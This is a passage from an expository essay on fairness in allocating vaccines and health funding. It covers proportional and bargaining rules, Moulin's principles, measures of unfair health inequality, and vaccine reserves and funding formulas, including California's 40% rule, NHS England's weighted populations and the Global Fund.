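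The condition makes most sense if a group's claim is the sum of its members' claims, which the argument for population share also assumes. But someone who cares about the outcome should want the allocation to change when finer data show where people are in more danger.

*Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (2026) weakens the condition by applying it only to claimants above a subsistence level. Claimants at or below that level get their claims in full. Together with a guaranteed minimum, this leads to a family of compromises between the proportional rule and constrained equal awards.

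With a subsistence level of 1, the transfer that turned claims of 1, 3 and 3 into 2, 2 and 3 would no longer count against a rule, because the first claimant is not above that level. A subsistence level could be a good way to protect small claimants whose identity is fixed. It would work less well for territories, because a large one might gain by dividing itself into small ones.

### Bargaining between benchmarks

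In *A Two-Step Proportional Rule for Division with Multiple References*, Mármol and Hinojosa (2019) propose another rule for combining benchmarks, which starts from the best each party could expect. They prove that the rule is equivalent to a negotiation in which each benchmark has its own representative, who wants every party to get as large a proportion of that benchmark as possible.

The negotiation results in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a standard answer to bargaining problems. It gives each side the same fraction of the best it could have achieved and makes that fraction as large as possible.

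We can work this out for the invented country if each representative tries to raise the lowest fair-share ratio by their own benchmark. The best either could achieve alone is 1, by imposing a proportional split. Let $t$ be the lowest ratio they can both guarantee. Each party's share $a_i$ must then be at least $t$ times its share of every benchmark, which means at least $t$ times the largest:

$$a_i \ge t \max_k b_{ik}$$

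Here $b_{ik}$ is party *i*'s share of benchmark *k*. The shares of the good add to 1, so the highest possible $t$ is 1 divided by the sum of the parties' largest benchmark shares. For A and B, that is 1 ÷ (0.40 + 0.75), or about 0.87. A gets 34.8% of the doses and B gets 65.2%.

On this reading, we find each party's largest benchmark share and then divide the good in proportion to those shares. This rule failed the boundary test, but there is now a good argument for it. A's ratio by deaths and B's ratio by population are both 0.87, so the two groups have equally strong complaints. Any other split would make the lowest of these ratios smaller. When A got 32%, for example, its ratio by deaths was only 0.80.

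Someone who wants to minimise the largest complaint therefore has a reason to accept that boundaries matter. This seems reasonable when the parties are few and long established, such as the states of a federation. The weighted average is safer for racial categories or census districts, because officials can redraw them.

Mármol and Hinojosa also require that the result not depend on the units used to measure each characteristic. The theorem of Ju and colleagues doesn't guarantee this. An allocator could add each group's population to its deaths and divide the doses in proportion to the totals. That rule meets all four conditions, but deaths would have a weight of only 0.1%, and A would get 25.0% of the doses. If the allocator counted population in thousands, the weights would be equal and A would get 32.5%.

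Adding this requirement to the four conditions leaves only weights that don't depend on the totals, though they may still depend on the supply. The weight on deaths then can't rise as an epidemic becomes more deadly, because doubling every group's deaths has the same effect on the numbers as changing the unit. Someone who thinks population is a good enough benchmark for a mild disease but not for a severe one should want that weight to rise. They could fix the units in advance instead of adding the requirement.

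The two-step rule needs no weights, but someone still has to decide which benchmarks to include. Adding years of life lost, of which A has 52%, would raise A's share from 34.8% to 40.9%. Listing deaths twice would change nothing under the two-step rule, but if every listed benchmark had equal weight, it would raise A's share from 32.5% to 35%.

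## Fairness criteria that conflict, and who answers for the outcome

Choosing which benchmarks to include requires a view about what entitles one person to more than another. In *Fair Distribution*, a chapter of the textbook *Fair division and collective welfare* (2003), the economist Hervé Moulin sorts the possible reasons into four principles. He illustrates them with an old story about four children and a flute.

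### Four reasons for unequal shares

One child has far fewer toys than the rest, so getting the flute would make up for a disadvantage, a principle Moulin calls compensation. Another child has cleaned and repaired the flute and could have it as a reward. A third child's father owns it, which gives that child a prior right. Moulin calls this right "exogenous" because it doesn't depend on who needs the flute or would use it well. The fourth child can play it, and everyone would enjoy the music, which is an argument from fitness.

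Moulin also applies the principles to wounded soldiers. Under compensation, the most badly hurt go first, and under reward, the bravest do. Under equal rights, everyone gets the same treatment or the same chance of it. Fitness means getting as many soldiers as possible back to fighting, even if one who needs intensive care dies so that several others can recover.

Suppose $u_i(y_i)$ is how well person *i* does with an amount $y_i$ of the good. Compensation makes $u_i(y_i)$ the same for everyone, and fitness makes the sum $\sum_i u_i(y_i)$ as large as possible. Equal prior rights make $y_i$ itself the same, whatever it does for people. If $u_i$ is a person's chance of surviving, we can match each principle to a division of the vaccine in the invented country:

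| Principle | Division of the doses | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Prior rights | By population | 25% |
| Compensation | Equal remaining risk | 54% |
| Reward | By past deaths, as amends | 77% |
| Fitness | Most deaths prevented | 83% |

The 77% comes from the version of the example in which a first wave had already hit A hard. The 83% applies if each group hands out its doses at random, and it drops to 17% if every group gives them to older people first.

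Moulin classes making amends for past harm as reward rather than "compensation", along with benefits for veterans. Applying reward could also mean favouring nurses who had risked infection, or giving less to a country whose government had let the virus spread.

The table omits the ordinary death share, which gives A 40%, because it matches none of the principles exactly. It puts A's share about halfway between equal doses and equal risk. Moulin doesn't treat the principles as exclusive, so someone who accepts both prior rights and compensation could defend 40% as a compromise, though they would have to explain why they chose that point.

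Years of life lost can serve both compensation and fitness. Emanuel and colleagues chose the measure partly because it combines giving priority to the disadvantaged with limiting harm.

### Equal treatment, equal access and equal health

Governments often promise fairness in health care without choosing a single principle of fairness. *Utilisation as a measure of equity* (Culyer et al., 1992) cites an earlier finding that some British policy documents implied equal treatment for equal need, others equal access to care, and others equal health. It adds that the same was true in several other rich countries.

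The health economists Anthony Culyer and Adam Wagstaff argued that these aims generally require different allocations. In *Need, equity and equality in health and health care* (1992), they compared several principles, including equal spending per head, spending in proportion to need, equal access and equal health. They concluded that all except equal health lead to anomalies, and developed the analysis in a 1993 article in the Journal of Health Economics.

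A small example shows the conflict. Two towns, Port and Ridge, each have 1,000 patients who are equally ill with the same disease, and the health service can afford 1,200 courses of treatment. A course adds three healthy years to a patient's life in Port but only one and a half in Ridge, where damp housing slows recovery. If every patient may apply on the same terms, 900 in Port and 600 in Ridge apply, and the service draws lots among them.

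| Aim | Courses in Port | Courses in Ridge | Years gained per patient, Port | Years gained per patient, Ridge | Total years gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment for equal need | 600 | 600 | 1.80 | 0.90 | 2,700 |
| Equal access | 720 | 480 | 2.16 | 0.72 | 2,880 |
| Equal health | 400 | 800 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 2,400 |
| Most health | 1,000 | 200 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 3,300 |

Patients who start out equally ill and get equal treatment end up with unequal health, the kind of anomaly Culyer and Wagstaff had in mind. The second row is also open to dispute. If fewer people in Ridge apply because the bus rarely runs, access wasn't equal.

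England used formulas based on equal access for equal need to divide money among about a hundred health authorities. Oliver (2001) points out that health inequalities may widen under that principle, for instance because well-informed people may be better at getting care. The government was reviewing the formulas at the time, partly to reduce those inequalities.

Culyer (2015), in *Efficiency, Equity and Equality in Health and Health Care*, again favours equal health. He argues that people need health to flourish, and that there is no acceptable reason for some to flourish more than others. But he also gives an example in which pursuing equal health means treating far fewer people. Two groups are alike except that one lives in the lowlands and the other in remote mountains, where each case costs five times as much to treat. A budget that could treat 600 people in the lowlands could treat only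 100 in each place if it had to treat equal numbers in both.

Culyer calls this a conflict "between equity and equity" rather than between equity and efficiency. By efficiency he means only that nobody's health can improve without someone else's getting worse, and both allocations meet that standard. Still, 400 fewer people get treated, which matters to anyone who cares about total health. Culyer's more modest conclusion, that health gains should count for more when they go to less healthy groups, seems easier to defend. It leaves open how much more they should count, and therefore how many lowlanders should go without treatment for each person treated in the mountains.

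### Separating circumstances from choices

Equal health is a less attractive aim if people's own choices cause some of the inequality. Moulin (2016), in *Fair Division of Manna*, says that differences justify compensation when people aren't responsible for them, and reward or penalty when they are. According to *Equal Opportunity and Luck*, a study of ageing in Canada, this has become the predominant kind of egalitarian theory in recent decades. On this view, inequality is unfair if it results from a poor childhood but fair if it results from freely chosen habits.

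Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2009), in *Unfair inequalities in health and health care*, looked for a way to measure only the unfair part. They set two conditions:

- Reward: the measure should not reflect differences that come from things people are responsible for.
- Compensation: if the measure is zero, any two people who behave the same way must have the same health.

Suppose a person's risk of dying is their circumstances (1 if good, 2 if bad) multiplied by their behaviour (1 if careful, 3 if careless):

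| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| Good circumstances | 1 | 3 |
| Bad circumstances | 2 | 6 |

Fleurbaey and Schokkaert's first measure, direct unfairness, removes the effect of behaviour by assigning everyone the same behaviour, called the reference value. If everyone is careful, the risks are 1 and 2, so the unfair gap is 1. If everyone is careless, the risks are 3 and 6, so the gap is 3, even though the people and the causes of death are the same.

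The other measure, the fairness gap, holds circumstances fixed instead. It is each person's risk minus the risk they would have if they kept their own behaviour but lived in the reference circumstances. If the reference is good circumstances, a careful person in bad circumstances has an unfair excess risk of 1, and a careless one has an excess of 3. If the reference is bad circumstances, people in bad circumstances have no excess, and people in good circumstances have an unfair advantage of 1 if they are careful and 3 if they are careless.

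Each measure satisfies one of the conditions fully and the other only at the reference value. Direct unfairness satisfies reward because it ignores how people actually behave. But it can violate compensation. If a government removed the disadvantage only for careful people, direct unfairness with careful behaviour as the reference would be zero, while careless people still had risks of 3 and 6. The fairness gap satisfies compensation but violates reward, because a person in bad circumstances has a larger unfair excess if they are careless.

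No other measure can do better in this example. Let $f(c,e)$ be the risk of a person with circumstances $c$ and behaviour $e$, and suppose we want to assign each person an unfair part of that risk. Reward means that the unfair part can't depend on behaviour, so we can write it as $u(c)$. Compensation means that when two people behave the same way, the whole difference between their risks counts as unfair:

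$$u(2) - u(1) = f(2,e) - f(1,e)$$

The left side is a single number, but the right side is 1 for careful people and 3 for careless ones, so the equation can't hold for both. It holds for every kind of behaviour only if circumstances add the same amount to everyone's risk, that is, if $f(c,e) = g(c) + h(e)$. If risk were circumstances plus behaviour instead of their product, the gap would be 1 whichever reference value we chose, and both conditions would hold.

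Using ratios sometimes avoids the need to choose. In the example, people in bad circumstances have twice the risk whether everyone is careful or careless. Zhang and Coyte (2020), in *Inequality of opportunity in healthcare expenditures*, use this to study medical spending in China. They assume that the effects of different causes multiply, and they measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which doesn't change when every figure is multiplied by the same number. Both measures then give the same answer at every reference value. They attribute 47.5% of the inequality in spending on hospital stays in 2015 to circumstances such as income, region and type of insurance.

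That solution assumes that the causes multiply and that ratios are what matter. Doubling the risk means one extra death for careful people and three for careless ones, so a vaccine planner can't treat the two gaps as equal. In the invented country, neither ratios nor differences are constant across age groups. A's relative risk is higher among people under 65, but the difference in deaths is larger among people over 65, at 200 per 100,000 compared with 80. Adjusting for age treats age as a legitimate cause of unequal deaths and uses the standard population as the reference value for age, so A's age-adjusted share changed with the standard.

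The reference value can change which policy looks fairer. Suppose that, among people in bad circumstances, one programme cuts the risk of careful people from 2 to 1 and another cuts the risk of careless people from 6 to 4. With careful behaviour as the reference, the first programme leaves a gap of 0 and the second a gap of 1, so the first looks fairer. With careless behaviour as the reference, the gaps are 3 and 1, so the second looks fairer. In *Reference value sensitivity of measures of unfair health inequality*, García-Gómez, Schokkaert and van Ourti (2013) found with Dutch mortality data that this is a real problem, and they suggest a statistical method for choosing the reference values. A method would make the choice consistent, but people could still disagree about whether it was the right one.

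### How much health inequality is unfair?

Brunori, Davillas and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based Recursive Partitioning to Estimate Unfair Health Inequalities in the United Kingdom*, applied both measures to the physical health of 18,016 adults. They counted sex, ethnicity, place of birth and parents' education and work as circumstances. For behaviour, they combined smoking, drinking, diet and exercise into one score. An algorithm then sorted people into 12 groups by these circumstances.

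The causes did interact, in that the same improvement in habits went with more than twice as much improvement in health in some groups as in others. As a result, the share of explained variation in health that counted as unfair under the fairness gap ranged from 30% to nearly 50%, depending on the reference group. Direct unfairness was lower, at close to 30% with the least healthy habits as the reference, 25% with the healthiest, and less than 25% with habits in between. All of these are percentages of the variation the model explained, which was only about a tenth of the total variation in people's health.

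One of their findings doesn't depend on a reference value. In the best-off group, even people with the worst habits had better predicted health than anyone in the worst-off group, however healthily they lived. That is stronger evidence of unfairness than any of the percentages, although it still relies on the survey's measure of behaviour. When Brunori and colleagues tried equally plausible measures of behaviour, their estimates of unfair inequality fell by as much as 28% or rose by as much as 23%.

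They also had to decide how far people are responsible for habits that their upbringing encouraged. A child of educated parents may find it much easier to eat fruit regularly. The economist John Roemer therefore compares people only with others from similar backgrounds, by asking whether someone eats more fruit than most people in their own group. Brunori and colleagues follow Roemer, but other researchers would hold people fully responsible for what they eat.

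Someone has to make such judgements before any calculation. *Distributional Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, a tutorial for people who evaluate health programmes, works through an example with sex, ethnicity and neighbourhood deprivation. An analyst can class the inequality linked to each as fair or unfair, which gives eight combinations. The tutorial uses the one in which only differences by sex count as fair, then sets sex at a reference value. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among at Risk Populations*, a recent plan for an eye-screening study, includes the same step.

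The formal results make these judgements easier to see and show which combinations of principles are impossible, but they do not show which principle to give up. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2011), in *Equity in health and health care*, regard it as an advantage that their framework can accommodate various ethical views. *Rawlsian equity* (2026) studies how to assign indivisible objects to people, and uses compensation as one of several conditions that single out a family of rules. Without that condition, the others also permit a rule that gives an object to whoever ranks it higher, which is a form of fitness. Similarly, the theorem on weighted averages fixed the form of the rule but left the weights open.

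### Governments that failed and governments that succeeded

A common objection to sending vaccine where people are dying also concerns responsibility. Critics say sending it there rewards governments that failed to control the virus and penalises those that succeeded.

We reuse the numbers from the previous example for four countries with equal populations. Each country's deaths now equal a number for its circumstances, such as crowded housing, multiplied by a number for its government's response, which is 1 if firm and 3 if weak. The last column shows what each country's share would be if all four governments had responded the same way.

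| Country | Deaths (thousands) | Share by population | Share by deaths | Share by deaths, same response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good circumstances, firm response | 1 | 25% | 8% | 17% |
| Bad circumstances, firm response | 2 | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| Good circumstances, weak response | 3 | 25% | 25% | 17% |
| Bad circumstances, weak response | 6 | 25% | 50% | 33% |

Allocating doses in proportion to deaths gives 75% of the doses to the two countries with weak responses, so the critics have a point. Adjusting for the response fixes this, and because the effects of the causes multiply together, the result is the same whichever response we use as the reference. But the adjustment gives the last country no more doses than the second, although people in the last country have been dying at three times the rate.

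Emanuel and colleagues defend the Fair Priority Model against the objection by arguing that the people at risk often had little say in what their government did. This seems right, and it weakens the objection more than they claim. Although a government chooses its response, for most of its citizens that response is a circumstance, like the housing they grew up in. If we classify it that way, the extra deaths in a badly governed country are unfair to the people who live there, and compensating them is a reason to send more vaccine.

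They also point out that doctors treat people regardless of responsibility, including smokers with lung cancer and malaria patients who didn't use bed nets. This comparison is weaker, because not everyone thinks medicine should ignore fault. Moulin's examples of reward include refusing free care to drug abusers and organ transplants to criminals. Still, it would be odd to hold patients less responsible for their own smoking than for their government's border policy.

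Emanuel and colleagues do allow one kind of penalty. If a government hoards doses for a ruling elite, later deliveries could depend on whether it distributes doses reasonably fairly. This fits their view that allocation should be forward-looking, since doses sent to such a government may do little good. They think withholding vaccine is otherwise rarely justified, because it puts too much of the burden on the population.

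The argument from incentives still applies to a forward-looking rule. If governments expect countries with more deaths to get more vaccine, they may have less reason to prevent deaths in the next pandemic. Suppose countries A and B have 40,000 and 60,000 recorded deaths, and the pool divides 30 million doses between them in proportion to those deaths. One more death in A brings it about 180 extra doses. If A hands them out at random and faces the same danger as in the original example, those doses prevent about 0.26 deaths. So if A's government does less to prevent deaths, the extra doses make up for only about a quarter of the lives lost, and A still has more deaths overall.

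That is a weak incentive for a government that cares about its people's lives, though it could matter to one that also saves money by doing less. Emanuel and colleagues add that Taiwan and New Zealand gained international influence by controlling the virus well. False reporting is probably the greater danger, because a government would receive the same 180 doses for an invented death without anyone dying.

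Countries that kept the virus out are a harder case. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each, and the virus kills one in 200 of those it infects. One country has closed its borders and had no deaths. In the other, 4 million people have caught the virus and 20,000 of them have died, leaving the survivors immune. If both countries lifted all their restrictions and everyone still susceptible caught the virus, 50,000 people would die in the first and 30,000 in the second. The country that suppressed the virus would then have 62.5% of the future deaths, but it would have none if it kept its borders closed until there was enough vaccine for everyone.

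A forward-looking allocator therefore has to assume a policy for each country, and that assumption works like a reference value. If the allocator assumes that the country with closed borders will keep them closed, that country goes to the back of the queue because of the sacrifice it is making. It could move up by reopening, but that would put up to 50,000 lives at risk. If the allocator assumes that both countries reopen, it may send doses to a place where nobody is dying while people die elsewhere.

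Emanuel and colleagues would deal with the sacrifice in the model's second phase, which counts poverty and lost income. They argue that deaths are more urgent than economic losses and that money can't make up for a death later. They also suggest that development aid might repair the economic damage better than vaccine would. These are good reasons to put lives first. But the second phase begins only when deaths have fallen worldwide, so a country that closed its borders may have to wait for other governments to control their epidemics. The second phase also counts only continuing losses, so a country that lost income to keep deaths low and has since recovered gets no credit.

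New Zealand could probably cope with the wait. A poor country that depends on tourism might not be able to, and asking it to wait is much harder to justify if the aid never arrives.

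## Rules that combine benchmarks: reserves and funding formulas

Governments and aid funds have to distribute vaccine or money even if no one has settled which benchmark is right, and many use more than one. A reserve splits the supply into parts, each with its own order of priority, while a funding formula combines several measures in one calculation.

Pathak and colleagues prefer a reserve to a single queue, because moving a group to the front of a queue can leave nothing for anyone else. Their example is ventilators in an influenza pandemic. New York and Minnesota dropped the idea of giving essential personnel priority. A reserve would have let them set aside some ventilators for those workers and leave the rest open to everyone.

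### What a 40% reserve means

Suppose there are 100 doses and one queue, in which people from deprived areas hold 30 of every 100 places. The government reserves 40 of the doses for them. The total they get depends on whether the reserved or the unreserved doses go out first.

If the open doses go first, the 60 people at the front of the queue get them, and 18 of those people come from deprived areas. The 40 reserved doses then go to the next 40 people from deprived areas, for a total of 58. This is an over-and-above reserve. If *s* is the share a group would get anyway and *r* is the size of the reserve, the group gets

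$$r + (1-r)s$$

If the reserved doses go first, they go to the 40 people from deprived areas nearest the front, who stretch back to about the 133rd place in the queue. The 60 open doses then go to the next people in line, who all come from other areas because the last of them is only at about the 86th place. Deprived areas therefore get exactly 40 doses. The reserve works as a guaranteed minimum, and the group gets whichever is larger, *r* or *s*.

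| Size of reserve | Group's share, over and above | Group's share, guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 44% | 30% |
| 40% | 58% | 40% |

A 20% reserve used as a minimum has no effect here, because the group would have received 30% without it. An official could announce such a reserve without changing how the doses are allocated.

In the invented country, A gets 25% of the doses if they are distributed by population. An over-and-above reserve of 20% raises this to 20% + 0.8 × 25% = 40%, which is A's share of deaths. A guaranteed minimum would have to be set at 40% to give A the same amount. Someone who compared the announced figures of 20% and 40% with A's share of deaths would think the government with the reserve was offering half of what A was due, though A gets 12 million doses under either rule.

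The over-and-above reserve is also a weighted average of two ways of dividing the doses, so the theorem on combining benchmarks can apply to it. A guaranteed minimum is not a weighted average, because it takes the larger of two shares.

### Reserving doses for deprived areas

Pathak and colleagues tested over-and-above reserves of 20% and 40% in their simulation of the CDC's influenza plan. They reserved the doses for people with high deprivation scores rather than directly for Black and Indigenous people, because American courts might strike down a racial rule. In 2007, the Supreme Court had ruled against using race directly to assign school places, and Chicago's schools then switched to neighbourhood measures. Pennsylvania was already using a deprivation index in its lottery for remdesivir, a COVID-19 drug, and Pathak and colleagues used the same cut-off, which covers the most deprived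 30%.

The reserve begins only after everyone in Tier 1 has had a dose. Pathak and colleagues thought a reserve would face more scrutiny if there wasn't yet enough vaccine for that tier.

Its effect on the Black and Indigenous share is largest at about 75 million doses:

| Reserve | Black and Indigenous share of doses | Ratio by deaths | Ratio by age-adjusted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.73 | 0.63 |
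| 20% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| 40% | 22% | 0.89 | 0.77 |

With the 40% reserve, these groups' share is 22%. The abstract says this "approaches" their share of deaths, while the text says it is still "well below" their share of deaths or age-adjusted deaths. The reserve closes about three-fifths of the gap measured by deaths and a little over a third of the gap measured by age-adjusted deaths, so "approaches" is fair for deaths but too generous for age-adjusted deaths.

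The reserve is large but does little to raise Black and Indigenous people's share of doses, because most of it goes to deprived people of other races. Of the 75 million doses, 25 million go to Tier 1 and 20 million are in the reserve. If Black and Indigenous people get 18% of the 55 million doses outside the reserve, they must get about a third of the reserved doses to reach 22% overall. On these rough figures, the reserve would have to be about two-thirds of the doses left after Tier 1 for their share of doses to match their share of deaths.

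A reserve defined by race would be far more targeted. When there are fewer than 100 million doses, reserving 5% for Black and Indigenous people has much the same effect as reserving 40% for deprived people. If the aim is to help those two groups, using the deprivation reserve to avoid a lawsuit is very inefficient, because it also gives doses to people of other races. Those doses are not wasted if the aim is to help people in bad housing and badly paid jobs. When Pathak and colleagues add Hispanic people to the category, the 40% reserve gives the three groups a combined share of doses larger than their share of deaths at 75 million doses.

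The reserve hardly changes how many doses each state gets, though several southern states gain modestly. With a 40% reserve, every deprived person has had a dose by the time the supply reaches 175 million doses, and the remaining doses follow the ordinary order.

### One national reserve or fifty state ones

The National Academies had recommended reserving 10% of the vaccine for the most vulnerable quarter of the population. Schmidt and colleagues asked whether it mattered if each state kept its own reserve or the country had one. They simulated the first 161 million doses in three ways:

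- Each state gets doses by population, with no reserve.
- Each state gets doses by population and reserves 10% for its own most vulnerable quarter.
- The country reserves 10% and sends it wherever the most vulnerable quarter of Americans live.

The first two give every state the same number of doses. The third gives more to states with many vulnerable people, such as New Mexico (36%), and less to states with few, such as New Hampshire (12%).

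If 90% of the doses follow population and 10% follow the number of vulnerable people, those percentages give New Mexico an estimated ratio by population of 0.9 + 0.1 × 36/25, or 1.04, and New Hampshire a ratio of 0.95. These changes are small for the states but matter more to the vulnerable people in them. The national reserve, spread evenly over the most vulnerable quarter of people, is about 0.20 doses each. New Mexico's reserve would be about 0.14 doses for each of its vulnerable people, because it has more of them than the state quota is based on.

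In New Hampshire, the state reserve is more than big enough for the people who are vulnerable by national standards, and half of it goes to people who aren't. This explains why, in the simulation, vulnerable people in states with few of them do about equally well under both kinds of reserve, while those in states with above-average numbers do better under the national one. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the national reserve is preferable, which seems right if a vulnerable person's claim doesn't depend on how many other vulnerable people live in their state. A governor who thinks each state has a claim to its population share would disagree.

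### California's 40% rule

California began using a much larger reserve in March 2021. By then, people in the top quarter of areas on the Healthy Places Index had received 34% of the state's doses, twice as many as people in the lowest quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California is reserving 40% of COVID-19 vaccine for the neediest* (2021). The state began sending 40% of its supply to the lowest quarter and 20% to each of the other three. Because this was a fixed split, the lowest quarter got no part of the other 60%. With an over-and-above reserve of 40%, it would also have shared in that 60% and received about 55% of the total supply.

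CapRadio reported at the time that officials chose 40% to equal the lowest quarter's share of the state's cases and deaths. In slides from that August, included in AcademyHealth's *Using Disadvantage Indices to Advance Health Equity*, a state health official also wrote that the two "matched". California is therefore a rare case of a government that named the death share as its benchmark and then set the share of doses equal to it.

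The Office of the Governor of California also described the change as doubling the allocation for the hardest-hit areas. If one quarter gets twice as much as each of the others, it gets two-fifths of the total, which is again 40%. Both reasons led to the same figure in March, but they could give different figures later. *The integration of health equity into policy to reduce disparities* (Kwan, Vargo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the lowest quarter of census tracts had 37% of the deaths in the period up to June 2021. Matching doses to deaths would have meant cutting the allocation slightly, while the doubling rule would have kept it at 40%.

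*California to give 40% of vaccine doses to vulnerable areas* (Ronayne and Har, 2021) reports that the state also had practical reasons for the policy. Mark Ghaly, its health secretary, said the aim was to cut transmission and reopen the economy. The state promised to loosen its limits on businesses once the lowest quarter had received 2 million doses, and again at 4 million. This gave people in richer areas a reason to want the doses to go elsewhere, which an appeal to fairness alone might not have done.

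The index combines 25 measures of local conditions. In the version on the state's slides, economic conditions count for 32%, education for 19% and transport for 16%, with the rest split among five other areas. The index's makers chose the weights that best predicted life expectancy at birth. They could not have chosen them to favour a vaccine plan, because the index came first. But a neighbourhood's life expectancy is only a rough guide to its risk from COVID-19. The index also leaves out race, which California law bars the state from using in such decisions.

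The state still set aside 70% of doses for people aged 65 and over and 30% for certain workers, and people in the lowest quarter had to qualify by age or occupation like everyone else. Later that month, the state began to base its allocations on the population aged 16 and over but kept the doubling, according to the California Governor's Office's *State Expands Vaccine Eligibility to 50+ Californians Starting April 1* (2021).

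The lowest quarter never received close to 40% of the injections. By the end of June it had received 9.0 million of the 41.6 million doses given in the state, or 22%, although 27% of Californians lived in the ZIP codes the state had chosen. After the rule was announced, the quarter received about 7.4 million of the 32.2 million doses given, or 23%. Its ratio for that period was about 0.85 against the population benchmark and 0.58 against the 40% benchmark.

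Part of the reason is that people from wealthier areas had been using access codes meant for poorer areas. The larger reason is probably that supply soon stopped limiting vaccinations. All adults became eligible in mid-April, which lowered the lowest quarter's share, according to the state's slides. Weekly vaccination rates did converge, and in June the lowest quarter had the highest rate of the four for the first time.

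Kwan and colleagues report an estimate that the policy averted 160,892 cases, 10,248 hospitalisations and 679 deaths in the lowest quarter over eight months. Christopher Hoover, who evaluated the policy, works for the state's public health department, according to Health Affairs' *Christopher Hoover on How Vaccine Targeting in California Improved Equity* (2024). His affiliation isn't a reason to dismiss the estimate. A more important limit is that the figures include deaths averted in the areas that got extra doses, but not any deaths that followed in the areas that got fewer. The net number of lives saved could therefore be smaller than 679.

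The estimate also implies one death averted for about every 237 cases averted, compared with one death for every 58 recorded cases in California as a whole up to then. Most of the infections prevented were probably among younger people, since the oldest had been eligible for weeks before the rule began.

### England's weighted populations

Reserves suit a one-off shortage, but a formula usually suits a health service that divides a budget every year. NHS England (2025) uses a formula that combines several measures into a single benchmark, the weighted population, to divide money among integrated care boards, the regional bodies that plan health services.

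The calculation starts with the people registered at each GP practice. For 2026/27 to 2028/29, NHS England publishes separate estimates of their need for hospital care, community services, mental health care, maternity care and prescriptions. It then uses avoidable mortality (deaths that prevention or treatment should mostly have averted) to adjust for unmet need and health inequalities. Finally, it adjusts for costs a board can't avoid, such as high local wages, remote hospitals and old building contracts.

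Need and avoidable mortality have different justifications. Estimates of need are usually based on how much care similar people have used in the past. We can use them to work out what it would take to give everyone the care that people like them already get, which fits the aim of equal access for equal need. But they miss people who were ill and never saw a doctor. Avoidable deaths are evidence of that missing care, and an area with many of them also has a stronger case for funding if the aim is equal health.

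Suppose two boards, North and South, have the same number of people and the same estimated need, but North has three-quarters of the avoidable deaths. If avoidable deaths have a weight of 10%, North's share of the money is

$$0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 75\% = 52.5\%$$

On a joint budget of £2 billion, North gets £50 million more than half. Doubling the weight would double that extra amount. In earlier rounds NHS England gave this adjustment a weight of about a tenth in its main budget, and acknowledged that this figure was a judgement. Studies of past spending could not have supplied it, because it depends on how much priority the service should give to closing the gap.

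The cost adjustment works differently because it is a multiplier. If care costs 10% more in North, its share rises from 52.5% to 54.9%, so that the money buys the amount of care set by the first calculation. This adjustment accepts the trade-off in Culyer's mountain example, where treating people in remote places meant treating fewer people overall. The NHS formula includes that choice with little explanation. A formula designed to buy the most health would move money away from places where care is expensive.

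### Burden and income in the Global Fund's formula

The Global Fund pays for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria programmes in poorer countries. Its latest round covers 2026 to 2028 and has $10.783 billion for countries. The Global Fund's *Description of the Grant Cycle 8 Allocation Methodology* (2026) begins by splitting this between the three diseases, and then uses a different measure of burden for each:

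| Disease | Share | Amount | Measure of a country's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 49.6% | $5.35 billion | People living with HIV, latest figures |
| Tuberculosis | 18.6% | $2.01 billion | New cases, plus ten times new drug-resistant cases, latest figures |
| Malaria | 31.8% | $3.43 billion | Cases and deaths, mostly from 2000 to 2004 |

The formula multiplies each country's share of the burden by a number between 0 and 1 that falls as national income per person rises, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The number is 1 for the poorest countries and starts to fall just above the line where the World Bank's lower-middle-income group begins. With three invented countries, the calculation looks like this:

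| Country | People with HIV | Income weight | Share of burden | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 1 million | 1.00 | 25% | 50% |
| Middle | 1 million | 0.50 | 25% | 25% |
| Richer | 2 million | 0.25 | 50% | 25% |

Measured by burden alone, the richer country's fair-share ratio is 0.5 and the poor country's is 2. The Global Fund gives the richer country less relative to its burden because that country can pay for more of its own programme. This resembles the proposal to count all the vaccine a country had, not just the doses from COVAX. If fairness concerns the treatment patients end up with, a donor should consider what the patients' own government can buy.

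Multiplying burden by income also ensures that a country with no malaria receives no malaria money, however poor it is. A weighted average that put half its weight on burden and half on poverty would send money to a poor country even if it had no malaria.

The measures of burden treat success differently. A country that prevents new tuberculosis cases loses money in the next round, but a country that treats its HIV patients well keeps them alive, so the number of people living with HIV stays high and so does its allocation. The Global Fund's *Allocation Methodology for Grant Cycle 8* (2024), a paper for its board, argues that deaths fail to capture what a country needs because HIV requires lifelong treatment. That is a strong reason to reject deaths as the benchmark for HIV, since falling deaths can mean more patients to pay for.

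For malaria, a country's success in reducing cases has little effect on the formula's result. The formula uses average cases and deaths from 2000 to 2004, scaled up for growth in the population at risk. If a country had a million cases a year among 10 million people at risk, and 18 million are at risk today, the formula counts 1.8 million cases, even if the country has since cut the real number to 200,000. A neighbour that started in the same position and made no progress also counts as 1.8 million. The two get equal amounts before any adjustment for income, whereas a formula based on recent cases would give the first country only 10% of their combined funding.

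The board paper says that the fund's technical partners recommended keeping the old years, and it notes that malaria rebounds quickly when control weakens. Together, these points make a good case for the old baseline, because a country that has driven malaria down with bed nets must keep buying them, so its recent cases understate what it needs. The old baseline also avoids penalizing a government for doing well, which was the critics' complaint about sending vaccine where people were dying. But it doesn't treat every government equally, because one that had already controlled malaria by 2000 is left with a permanently low baseline.

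As an exception, the formula uses the latest five years of data for five countries with sustained epidemics. So a large enough increase in malaria can raise a country's allocation, but a decrease doesn't lower it. This seems a reasonable response to an emergency, though it becomes harder to defend if more countries ask for the same treatment.

A formula can use an old baseline without anyone having decided that newer residents have a weaker claim. The US government divided COVID-19 vaccine among the states using adult population estimates from 2014 to 2018, which shortchanged fast-growing Nevada, according to a newspaper report summarised in KFF Health News' *California To Set Aside 40% Of Doses For At-Risk Communities*.

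### Who loses when the split changes

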